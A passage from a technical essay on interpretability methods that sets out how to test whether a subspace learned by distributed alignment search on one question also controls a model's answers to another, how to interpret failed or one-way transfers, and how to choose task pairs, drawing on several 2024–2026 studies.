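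- **Reversed answers.** The experimenter copies the value from a run that asks whether the price is within the bounds into one that asks whether it is outside them. If the copied value means "within", the answer should be "no". If it means "say yes", the answer should be "yes". This requires source and base runs with different questions. If both ask the reversed question, the source's own answer is also the predicted one, and the two explanations agree.
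- **Earlier layers.** In the invented network, moving the test from layer 20 to layer 10 is enough to show that the questions are separate.
- **Removing the output direction.** The experimenter takes out the part of the learned subspace that lies along the output direction and repeats the swap.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies the last two to a model's choice between external tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. Near the last layer, a direction built only from the output weights of the tools' names switched at least as many choices as the learned direction. Removing the learned direction's component along that output direction had a large effect there but almost none in the middle layers. A middle-layer result that persists after this removal is therefore much better evidence than a late-layer result.

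Tasks can also share late processing that isn't tied to particular answer words. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected states from models as they generated answers in arithmetic, commonsense and other tasks, and looked for directions along which the states of every task varied. These made up only a few percent of the dimensions. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of other directions, or other directions with the same amount of activation, left it almost unchanged. Removing the shared directions still reduced accuracy on a task when that task was left out of the search.

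A learned subspace that overlaps these common directions could affect many tasks, whatever variable the researcher meant to find. Shao and colleagues removed the directions rather than swapping values along them, so their result does not show that swapping values in such a subspace would produce the *right* answers. Their result is still a good reason to include an unrelated control task that ends in the same kind of decision.

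### Words in the prompts

If the training pairs differ only in "Lisbon" and "Cairo", DAS may find a subspace that encodes which city name appears in the story rather than where Ana lives. This subspace would transfer to the continent question because both questions follow the same story. To tell the two possibilities apart, the experimenter can add a colleague who lives in another city and let only the colleague's city differ between source and base. Swapping a subspace that encodes Ana's home should then leave the answer unchanged. The experimenter can also replace "Cairo" with "the capital of Egypt", which removes the city name without changing where Ana lives.

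Steele and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the subspace that makes a model answer from a character's belief instead of from reality. They trained the subspace on sentences with "believes", and it also worked on sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced". This shows that the subspace doesn't just detect the verb "believes", although they tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Using a second language removes most shared words, but translation within the model could then explain the transfer. New answer words control for this, and in the multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues, only the directions for grammatical number clearly passed that test. Boguraev and colleagues also count the stronger transfer between grammatically similar languages as evidence against translation, but these languages also have related vocabularies, which could produce the same pattern.

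### Does transfer answer the charge of overfitting?

DAS searches for directions that give the predicted answers, so a good score may reflect the search more than the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a well-fitting map as sufficient evidence for the high-level model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the related worry that the variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

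Steele and colleagues reply that they would not expect an overfit direction to transfer. Their subspaces, trained on one kind of context such as a belief or a hypothetical situation, also controlled the answer in other kinds. This is a good reply to one form of the overfitting objection, that the direction exploits accidental features of the training prompts. Such a direction should fail on prompts that lack those features, as the directions learned on a random network did in the Alpaca study.

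But overfitting can also rely on something both tasks share. All the contexts used the same four colour words and ended with another mention of the object. The output direction in the invented network transfers perfectly for a similar reason.

The choice of layer makes the problem worse in one of the models. Steele and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 31 to 33 of Qwen write colours into the output, and they intervened at layer 34. They describe their sites as lying at or before this stage, but in Qwen the site comes after it. In Pythia the site is layer 19, which falls among the heads that write the colours, in layers 16 to 20. The site clearly comes before these heads only in Falcon3, where it is layer 13 and the heads are in layers 19 to 21. Falcon3 also had the lowest transfer index, 0.71.

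Steele and colleagues have some evidence against a simple output effect. In their test with paintings, the source's own colour rarely appeared in the answer. They also found a direction separating "in reality" from "in the movie" that carried over between properties such as hair, wealth and size, with accuracies of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.89 in Pythia. However, they used this direction to classify states, and it was not the subspace they swapped. A more direct test would be to swap the same subspace for a property with different answer words.

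### Stored values and normal use

Even if all four premises hold, the model might look up Ana's city separately for each question, so a shared code does not imply a common stored state.

The cup experiments show signs of such repeated reading. Steele and colleagues gave the model two objects and used a probe to read their colours from its state at the last mention of one of them. The probe recovered that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the other object's, and the advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model looks the colour up in the text when it needs it instead of keeping it in its state. Probe results can't establish how the model produces its answer, but these fit the finding that the subspace for reporting a colour did not control the rule based on that colour.

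A successful transfer does not establish that the model relies on the subspace when nobody intervenes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that patching finds a sufficient way to control the output, but does not show that this is *the* mechanism or that the output depends on it. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

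Researchers test whether the model relies on the subspace by removing it from ordinary runs. Steele and colleagues did this with a subspace at the end of the question that selects whether the model reports a belief or reality.

| Model | Question about | Accuracy before | After removing the matching subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
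| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect, so these models seem to depend on the directions that DAS found. But each row shows only the effect of removing a subspace on the question it came from. To show that two tasks rely on the *same* directions, the researcher has to remove the training task's subspace during the test task, as Riemenschneider and Frank did with their two artificial languages.

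Removing a component can fail to reveal that the model uses it. If one attention head normally supplies Ana's city and a second takes over when the first fails, removing the first head's output doesn't change the answer. The removal can also be incomplete. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated subspaces for the language of a text and projected them out, but a linear probe could still identify the language afterwards. The most prominent directions were also not reliably the ones that changed the model's behaviour most.

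The arithmetic models with two languages passed the removal test even though the same directions held numbers arranged differently for each language. A claim that two tasks normally use the same code therefore needs support from both removal and swapping tests.

### Which variable did the researcher find?

In Ana's example, transfer between the two questions is as good evidence for *Country* as for *City*, the variable we have assumed so far. For most places, the country alone determines both the main language and the continent, so intervening on a subspace that holds only the country would change "Portuguese" to "Arabic" and "Europe" to "Africa" just as well.

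In causal inference, a quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out all but one of its possible values. Often the evidence only narrows the candidates down to an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that predict the same results in every test so far. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on such texts can't separate the two, however well it fits. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

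A third question can distinguish *City* from *Country* in Ana's case. If the source story has Porto instead of Lisbon and the question is which river runs through her city, *City* predicts that the swap changes the answer, while *Country* predicts that it does not. No number of questions about language or continent would distinguish the two.

Sometimes researchers find the wider variable only by testing a task where transfer should fail. In the belief study by Steele and colleagues, the subspace trained at the token for a believed colour also controlled answers about the real colour, so it represents the colour the text gives an object, whether in belief or in reality. A researcher who had tested only different kinds of belief would have seen excellent transfer and called the subspace a belief variable. A probe at the same token could tell belief from reality without error in layers 1 to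 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the information that would justify this name was present, but it was not in the subspace that controlled the answer.

When two candidates usually agree, the most useful examples are those where they conflict. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies this idea to probes that seem to detect whether a model's answer is correct but might instead detect whether the model *judges* it to be correct. Both explanations make the same prediction on most examples, so the study looks at cases where the model misjudges its answer and the two predict opposite rankings. The Porto example applies the same design to swaps.

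Identifying the variable does not determine its exact representation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from a high-level model that already fits, with a block of the network's state assigned to each variable, and examines which changes to the representation preserve the fit. This helps researchers decide whether two learned subspaces can count as the same, but it cannot show whether *City* was the right name, because the theory takes the high-level model as given.

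### Partial and one-way transfer

A transfer index of 0.5 does not mean that the tasks share half a variable. Suppose each task represents a yes-or-no variable along one direction, and the two directions are at an angle $\theta$. In the test task, the state is −1 or +1 along its own direction, and the answer depends on the sign. Swapping along the training task's direction transmits only a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the change, so a base value of −1 becomes

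$$-1 + 2\cos^2\theta.$$

At 40 degrees the result is 0.17 and the answer flips. At 50 degrees it is −0.17 and the answer stays the same. The effect falls only from 59% to 41% of the full change, but accuracy drops from 100% to 0. Real inputs vary in how far they are from the boundary, which makes the drop more gradual. An accuracy of 50% could mean that every swap has a moderate effect, or that half of the swaps work fully and the other half have no effect. The second pattern would suggest that the model uses the shared code only for some inputs. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need the effect of each swap as well as the average accuracy.

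Partial transfer can also mean that two tasks arrange their values similarly but along different directions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) moved vectors that represent combinations of inputs from one subject domain to another. Moving them directly gave inconsistent results for one of the two kinds of vector. Both kinds transferred better when the two domains' subspaces were first aligned on 70% of the data and transfer was tested on the rest. As with numbers in text and images in Gemma, this is evidence of a similar structure, but not of a shared code in the strict sense.

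One-way transfer often means that one task needs a more detailed variable than the other, as with countries and continents. But it can also occur when the tasks share no code. In the invented network, the two-dimensional subspace spanned by the first two axes at layer 10 works perfectly on the price question, where the second entry is always 0, so swapping it changes nothing. The same subspace works perfectly on the grammar question, which uses the second axis. A one-dimensional subspace trained on grammar has no effect on the price question. Transfer works only from prices to grammar because the two-dimensional subspace includes the axes for both variables, not because the price variable contains the grammar variable.

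This is unlikely when DAS selects only a few directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions, since an unused direction would have to match the other task's code by chance. It becomes a concern when DAS selects hundreds of dimensions or, as in the failed search for the carried 1, about half of them. Comparing the result with that of a random subspace of the same size gives some protection. The researcher can also reduce the rank until the score on the training task starts to fall, then repeat the transfer with the smallest subspace that still works.

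## What a failed transfer shows

Suppose the subspace learned on Ana's language question has no effect on her continent question, so a Cairo source leaves the answer at "Europe". The model may use separate variables for the two questions. But the swap can also fail when they share a variable, if the model can't answer continent questions, if DAS didn't find the city, if the city sits at a different layer or token in the two tasks, or if the model doesn't handle all the continent prompts in the same way.

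Researchers should check the assumptions in that order. The first two checks take little effort, and if either fails, the later ones are hard to interpret.

### Can the model do the test task?

A model that gets only a fifth of continent questions right will rarely answer "Africa" after a swap, however good the subspace is. For this reason, Steele and colleagues could draw no conclusion from Pythia in their rule experiment.

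A model's measured ability can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used short texts that place objects in seven boxes and then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model had to complete a sentence like "Box 1 contains the". When one instruction had affected the box being asked about, Llama-3.1-70B listed exactly the right objects in 28.8% of cases without worked examples and 91.3% with two. For CodeLlama-13B, the figures were 5.1% and 16.1%. A transfer test that used these texts without worked examples could fail in both models simply because they often get the answer wrong.

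The choice of score can also make a transfer look like a failure. With a single "Put" instruction, CodeLlama started its answer with a correct object in 91% of cases but gave the complete list in only 19%. It usually named either the object that was in the box from the start or the one added later, but rarely both. Tang and colleagues therefore looked only at the first object when they traced this mechanism. A transfer experiment on CodeLlama would have to do the same, or it would count the model's incomplete lists as failed swaps.

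The usual remedy is to keep only base and source prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention. The result then applies only to those prompts, so researchers should also report how many they discarded.

### Does the subspace work on its own task?

The next check is the within-task ceiling, which is how well interventions on the subspace work on fresh examples of the task it was found on. If they fail there, their failure on another task doesn't show whether the two tasks use different variables.

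*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* stopped at this point in its search for the carried 1, with an IIA of 1.6% in one version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 12.5% in a later one. It used pairs of sums in which swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. For example, the units column in 2314 + 1423 = 3737 gives 7 with nothing to carry. In 5128 + 2349 = 7477, it also gives 7 but carries a 1. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change 3737 to 3747. In the earlier version, the learned swap changed the target digit in only 1.6% of pairs but altered other digits in 37.5%.

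If this subspace also failed on subtraction, where borrowing a 1 plays a similar role to carrying in addition, we would learn nothing about whether addition and subtraction share a variable.

A low ceiling may mean that the variable doesn't exist, that it is at another site, that the network represents it non-linearly, or that the training went wrong. To narrow these down, the carry study used probes at the end of the prompt. They identified the carry into a column in 71 to 74% of cases, compared with 57% from always guessing the more common value, so the state contains some information about the carry. But pushing the state along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions.

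Whole-state patching failed as well. Replacing the entire state at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, at layer 27 of 32, never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 pairs, and the average effect on the target digit was practically zero. Poorly chosen DAS directions therefore don't fully explain the failure at this site. One possible reason is that the model writes out its working and can reread a carry from its own text. In the later version, blocking attention to both the step that produces a carry and the step that uses it disrupted the digit more than blocking random pairs of steps. However, this also disturbed other digits, so the study doesn't attribute the whole effect to the carry.

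### Is the information spread over several positions?

A subspace can work perfectly on its own task and still fail on another because that task keeps the relevant information elsewhere. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example of information that no single position controls. Cheng and Zhang copied whole states, and their variable was the task the model was performing rather than a value such as a city.

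Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new input. They averaged the states from several prompts for one task, copied the average into a prompt for another, and counted a success when the model performed the first task. Copying at the last token of the examples failed at all 28 layers, and copying at the first token of the new input also failed. Yet from layer 4 on, a classifier could identify the task without error from the state at the last token of the examples. When they overwrote that token's state with zeros or noise at layer 14, the model still did the task, so it must have had the information elsewhere too.

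They then copied the states of all the example tokens at once. In 96% of 50 trials at layer 8, this made the model write the word in capitals instead of repeating it. Copying only the states of the answer tokens in the examples worked in 94% of trials, and copying only those of the input tokens never worked. The effect depended on replacing many tokens at once, so testing positions one at a time would have missed it. Across three pairs of tasks, replacing the states of up to seven of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked in at most 1% of cases, replacing ten worked in 10%, and replacing all of them worked in 90%.

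Even with all the example tokens, only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50%. The model performs all eight tasks with 96 to 100% accuracy, so the low scores are not explained by an inability to do the tasks. But seven of the 0% scores are not evidence about transfer. Cheng and Zhang took the inputs from the base task, and one of the copied tasks was doubling a number. None of the other seven tasks had numbers as inputs, and a word like "cat" cannot be doubled. Each pair was also tested on only ten inputs, and zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%.

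Other failures seem to come from the format of the answer. Copying states never worked between "write the word in capitals" and the same task with a full stop after the word, or between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". But copying between a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative" and one with "good" and "bad" worked in 95 to 100% of cases. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the copied states hold a template for the output rather than an abstract task. So a transfer can fail even when two prompts ask for the same operation.

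### Is it active only at certain tokens?

Information can also become usable at one token and stop being usable at the next. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which each example has one line starting with "Q:" and another starting with "A:". They copied the state at the colon after the last "A" into a prompt with no examples. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this was often enough to make the model perform the task. Copying the state at the other recurring tokens, such as "Q" or "A", had almost no effect on most tasks.

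A classifier could identify the task at nearly all of these tokens. For most tasks, a classifier trained on the other tokens also recognised the task at the final colon without error. Comparing classifiers would therefore have suggested that all the tokens represent the task in the same way, although only one of them could make the model start the task.

The usable state can also cover only one part of the answer. In one task, the prompt gives "opponent, iDisk" and the model should answer "ally, Apple", the opposite of the first word and the maker of the second. The state at the colon made the model do only the first part. Li and colleagues then tried to trigger the second part at the comma in the answer. Across six models, copying the colon's state there gave the right next word in 0.1 to 0.4% of cases, compared with 20 to 46% for the state from the matching comma.

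These results may also explain why Cheng and Zhang found no single position that worked. The positions they tested do not seem to include the last token before the answer, where Li and colleagues had the most success. Cheng and Zhang's base prompts also contained five examples of a competing task, while Li and colleagues' contained none.

Researchers running a cross-task test should therefore match tokens by their role in the prompt rather than by counting from the start or the end. If the language question ends in a question mark and the continent question ends in "Answer:", the last tokens may not have the same role. The order of the prompt also matters, since filter heads stopped working almost completely when the question came before the list. Patching the whole state at every layer and token of the test task shows where to look, but the scan has to include groups of tokens as well as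 single ones.

### Is the test task really one task?

Even at the right site, a subspace may fail on some prompts because the model solves them in another way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this with circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks, including the name task and the task of remembering which object is in which box. Variants of the same task differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter, but not in what the model had to do. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task.

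| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the text reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the other variant's circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Many of the 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction may therefore have failed only partially in the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence for different mechanisms.

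The same could happen with a learned subspace. If DAS trains on stories that mention Ana's city in the first sentence, and the continent prompts mention it in the eighth, the transfer may fail because of the city's position rather than the question. The simplest check is to test the subspace on language questions with the city in the eighth sentence. If it fails there too, the failed transfer doesn't show that the language and continent tasks use different variables.

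Researchers don't always know which variants matter, so Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts automatically by which connections in the network contributed to the answer. The grouping largely separated the variants in the seven clearest cases, but for the other pairs it revealed no more structure than random grouping did.

### Three follow-up experiments

If the failure survives these checks, three further experiments show what kind of failure it is.

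The first is whole-state patching at the same site in the test task. If copying the entire state from a Cairo run into a Lisbon run leaves the answer to the continent question at "Europe", the site does not control that answer, and no subspace there should be expected to. The experiment then has to move to another site or patch several at once. If the answer changes to "Africa", the state contains the information used to answer the continent question, and the problem is the choice of directions.

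The second is to train a new subspace on the continent question at this site. If the new subspace works on fresh examples, DAS can find the variable there, so the transfer didn't fail because the representation is purely non-linear. If the new subspace fails but whole-state patching works, the high-level model may be wrong for this task, or the network may store the variable in a form that a linear swap cannot isolate.

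The third is to train one subspace on both questions together, because DAS may have picked up directions that only the training task uses, in addition to the shared ones. For example, suppose a network has state $(h_1, h_2)$, and let $c$ be 1 or −1. In language runs, the state is $(c, c)$ and the answer depends on whether $2h_1 + h_2$ is above 0. In continent runs, the state is $(c, 0)$ and the answer depends on whether $h_1$ is above 0.5. The first axis is a shared code, since swapping along it changes both answers correctly.

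DAS trained on language alone would settle close to the direction (0.8, 0.6), because this direction has nearly the largest effect on the language answer. With a base value of −1 and a source value of 1, the swap changes the language state from (−1, −1) to (1.24, 0.68), and the answer flips. In a continent run, the same swap changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0.28, 0.96). The first entry is still below 0.5, so the transfer fails. Joint training would penalise this direction and could find the first axis instead.

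Success in joint training doesn't establish a shared code, because a joint subspace with enough dimensions can contain two separate codes. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent problem for circuits by searching for one circuit in Llama on a mixture of addition and box prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
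|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The joint circuit works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the joint circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the box circuit, and 2% are in neither.

With DAS, limiting the rank guards against this. Suppose each task uses one direction and the two are at right angles. A joint direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first transmits at most $\cos^2\theta$ of the change in one task and $\sin^2\theta$ in the other. These add up to 1, so they can't both exceed one half. If each answer flips only when more than half of the change is transmitted, a single direction can't flip both. A two-dimensional subspace could contain both directions, so joint training would succeed even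 without a shared variable. The joint subspace should therefore have no more dimensions than either task needs alone. Training a joint subspace of the same rank on the language question and an unrelated one, such as which relative Ana lives with, also helps by showing how well joint training does without a shared variable.

Boguraev and colleagues used nearly this design in their leave-one-out experiments on filler-gap sentences, where they trained a single direction on six constructions at once. One direction cannot hold six separate codes, so its strong effects at the verb are hard to explain by unrelated mechanisms.

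| Whole state in the test task | Subspace trained on the test task | Joint subspace of limited rank | Likely explanation of the failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | – | – | The test task does not depend on this site |
| Works | Fails | – | Non-linear representation, or the wrong high-level variable |
| Works | Works | Works | A shared code exists, and the first subspace included other directions |
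| Works | Works | Fails | The tasks use different directions at this site |

Only the last row supports the claim that the two tasks use separate codes. Even then, the model may arrange the values in the same pattern along different directions in each task, as Gemma does with numbers in text and images. It may also read the city from one stored value at an earlier layer and then encode it differently for each task.

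### Evidence for separate computation

A model might also work out each answer from the text without storing a common intermediate result. Tang and colleagues found some evidence for this in their experiments with boxes. One hypothesis was that the model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads the instructions. Another was that it collects the relevant facts only once it knows which box the question is about.

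The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the last token before the answer. The first predicted which box each object was in, and its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The second predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). The researchers also looked for partial results at the end of each instruction, such as the contents of Box 1 after the watch goes in. Of the objects that a probe identified as present at that point, only 13% were actually there, compared with 57% at the end of the question. Results in Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern.

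This is evidence against one complete record at the last token, but a model could still store the contents of each box at a different place in the text and use the same record for all questions. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the network lacks a variable.

Tang and colleagues' interventions suggest that the model does store some information before it processes the question. An instruction to remove an object leaves a "removed" mark on that object's token. When the researchers erased the mark in an early layer, the model listed the object again. The mark seems to apply to the object in every box. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

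The mark comes before the question, so it is the same whichever box the user asks about. The model also uses the same code at the last token for describing a box's first contents and for putting something new into it. Subspaces that carry an object's place in the order of the text worked about equally well for both operations, even though some of the attention heads differed. The model therefore seems to combine the facts separately for each question while using shared stored pieces and codes.

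In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) changed the question while keeping the facts the same. For example, the facts might be that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and the question might be about either of them. Shu measured how the model's state at a token in the question depends on whether the two colours match. In the middle layers, 94% of this signal in GPT-2 Small, 87% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 82% in Llama-3.2-1B was the same whoever the question was about. When the texts also gave shapes, the colour signal was about as strong in questions about shape as in questions about colour, and the same was true of the shape signal. So the models represent relations between facts even when the answer doesn't require them.

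But the signal is at a token in the question, so the model may compute it anew in each run. The signal also has little influence on the answer. Shu removed it, then put back either a direction learned from texts with other names or a random direction. The learned direction brought the model's preference for the right colour closer to normal than the random one did, but only by 0.005 in Qwen and 0.009 in Llama, measured as a difference in output scores.

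Another of Shu's results shows how a transfer can fail after the point of the intervention. Adding one fixed vector to Qwen's state raised the preference for the right colour by 0.0030 when the answers were "orange" and "purple". In a second set of prompts, worded differently and with the answers "red" and "blue", the same vector lowered that preference by 0.0022. The later layers responded to the vector in opposite ways in the two sets. An experimenter who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model does not use this direction on those prompts. Reporting the sign and size of an effect, not just whether the answer changed as predicted, guards against this mistake.

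For Ana, the following pattern of results would support separate computation:

1. Whole-state patching changes both answers, and a subspace trained on each question works on fresh examples of that question.
2. Neither subspace works on the other question, at any layer or token where it works on its own.
3. A joint subspace of limited rank does no better on the two questions than on one of them paired with an unrelated question.
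4. A different variable, such as which person the question is about, does transfer at the same sites. This shows that the method can detect sharing when it exists.
5. No edit to the story changes Ana's city alone for both questions.

Both computations use the word "Lisbon", even if they share nothing else. Changing its representation in an early layer would therefore change the answers about Ana's language and continent, even if the model stored no variable for where she lives. The story says that Ana's brother lives in Lisbon and that she lives with him, so the same edit would also change the answers about him. If the model had stored a city for Ana herself, some edit should change the answers about her without changing those about her brother. If a thorough search finds only edits that change the answers about both people, the model probably works out Ana's city again for each question.

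The failure of Qwen's colour subspace to change the recipient fits the second point, but only at one late layer and in one direction.

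## Choosing which tasks to pair

The choice of tasks causes many failed transfers and some misleading successes. A researcher can avoid most of these problems before running any swaps.

### What a pair needs

The model has to do both tasks well, because a swap can't reliably produce "Africa" in a model that often gets continents wrong. Steele and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy on every question involved before they ran swaps on nested contexts, such as a painting of a photograph. The painting-of-a-photograph prompt failed at first, so they rewrote it. They also found that models could not keep "X might believe the cup is blue" apart from what X actually believes, and there is nothing to swap if the model doesn't hold a separate value for each.

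The variable must appear in both high-level models and take the same values in each. If the language stories name cities and the continent stories name countries, the researcher has to translate between them, and a failed intervention could be due to the translation.

A change in the variable also has to change the answer in both tasks, and whether it does depends on the exact prompt. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studied prompts that contain a false claim, such as "The grass is definitely purple", and tested how the claim's authoritative tone affects whether the model repeats it or answers from its own knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often the model followed the claim by only about one percentage point. A swap between two such prompts should therefore barely change the answer,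 even if it transfers the variable correctly. In questions about countries, authority changed the model's choice by 45 points, but by only 12 when the prompt included redundant sentences that left the facts the same. Researchers should therefore measure the variable's normal effect on the same prompts they will use for the swaps.

The answer words should differ between the tasks, so that a direction for particular words can't explain the transfer. This is impossible in arithmetic, because 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 are both 52. Juan and colleagues instead split each of their 22-dimensional subspaces into nine directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that it doesn't use. When two numbers had the same first digit, as 52 and 57 do, swapping only the 13 unused directions left that digit unchanged but produced the predicted second digit in 78% of cases. Because Gemma writes numbers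 one digit at a time, this means the subspaces hold information about more than the next digit.

The tasks should also differ in wording and format, but not so much that the researcher can no longer match positions between them. In a multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues had to leave out the verb position for German and Dutch embedded questions because these languages put the verb at the end of the clause. In French, "que" and "il" merged into the single token "qu'il", which stood for two positions. A reasonable compromise is to vary the wording everywhere except at the tokens where the swap takes place, for instance by ending every prompt with "Answer:".

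### Interchangeable stories and questions

Variengien and Winsor wrote explicit rules for ORION, their collection of retrieval tasks. They describe each story as a small table with rows such as "Valencia, city" and "Christopher, main character". A request selects a row by its role and returns the name. The rules are:

1. Every prompt fits this description, so the same experiment can run on every task without new definitions.
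2. Every request in a task makes sense with every story in that task, so each pair of runs has a predicted answer.
3. Different requests about the same story have different answers, and the next token is enough to tell them apart.
4. Exactly one row matches each request, so there is one right answer.
5. The collection covers several domains and levels of difficulty, which allows comparisons.

A program checks the second, third and fourth rules automatically.

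ORION applies the second rule only within a task. In a cross-task experiment, every story must also work with the other task's questions. The simplest way to ensure this is to write one set of stories and ask every question about each one.

The third rule excludes some stories that look harmless, such as one in which Ana lives in Lisbon and her boss lives in Madrid. Both cities are in Europe, so if the answer is still "Europe" after a swap, the researcher can't tell whether the model was still using Ana's city or had switched to her boss's.

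### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A transfer test checks whether a swap learned on one question also changes the answer to another. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested for the opposite, a swap that changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone. They ran the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced part of its state at "Paris" with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". If that part holds the continent and nothing else, the model should answer "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

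Their *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value. Their *Iso* score is the share that leave the other attributes at the base's values. The overall score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities it had not seen in training and, separately, on new prompt templates. These are some of the results for Llama2-7B, in percent:

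| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing has an Iso of 100% on prompts the model answers correctly, so it scores at least 50%. Autoencoder features scored slightly worse than this baseline, and DAS scored only a little better.

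Huang and colleagues extended DAS to multi-task DAS, which also penalises changes to the other attributes during training. With plain DAS, intervening on a subspace trained for any attribute of a city also changed the city's continent and time zone. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs.

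These results make the experiment on Ana harder to interpret. Intervening on a subspace that plain DAS learned from the question about her language might also change the model's answer about her continent. That could happen because the model uses one value for both answers, or because the subspace also includes separate directions for the continent. Multi-task DAS would not help if it was trained to keep the continent fixed, because that training would prevent the transfer being tested. Neither outcome would therefore be evidence about whether the two tasks share a city variable.

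 The penalty should instead cover only facts that don't depend on where Ana lives, such as her job.

Multi-task DAS is still useful as a follow-up. If it finds a subspace where interventions change the model's answer about Ana's language but reliably preserve its answer about her continent, then later layers use at least partly different information for the two answers. That is evidence against a single city value at that site. The result may depend on the layer, since Huang and colleagues found that Iso for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

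Separating attributes has remained difficult. Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's cities in their benchmark and balanced the prompts so that half ask about the swapped attribute, so an intervention that does nothing again scores at least 50%. In Gemma-2, DAS scored highest of their five methods, with 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country at the best layer. *SAEBench* (2025) and *C²R* (2026) use RAVEL to test sparse autoencoders. In *C²R*, a new training method scored about the same as the ordinary one.

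### Ordering pairs by what they can show

Suppose DAS has learned a subspace on the question "Which language do people speak where Ana lives?" The table lists four questions to test it on, from closest to most distant, followed by two negative controls. "Changes" means the answer changes to the predicted one or, for the controls, to the source's answer. The source story differs from the base story in every relevant fact, including Ana's job and favourite author.

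| Relation to the training task | Test question | Shared variable | Shared output direction only | Separate computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, reworded | What do Ana's neighbours speak? | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Same variable, same answers | In which language is Ana's local newspaper? | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Same variable, different answers | On which continent does Ana live? | Changes | Stays | Stays |
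| Same variable, different later operation | Does Ana live in the same country as Omar? | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Different variable, same answers | In which language did Ana's favourite author write? | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Different variable, different answers | What is Ana's job? | Stays | Stays | Stays |

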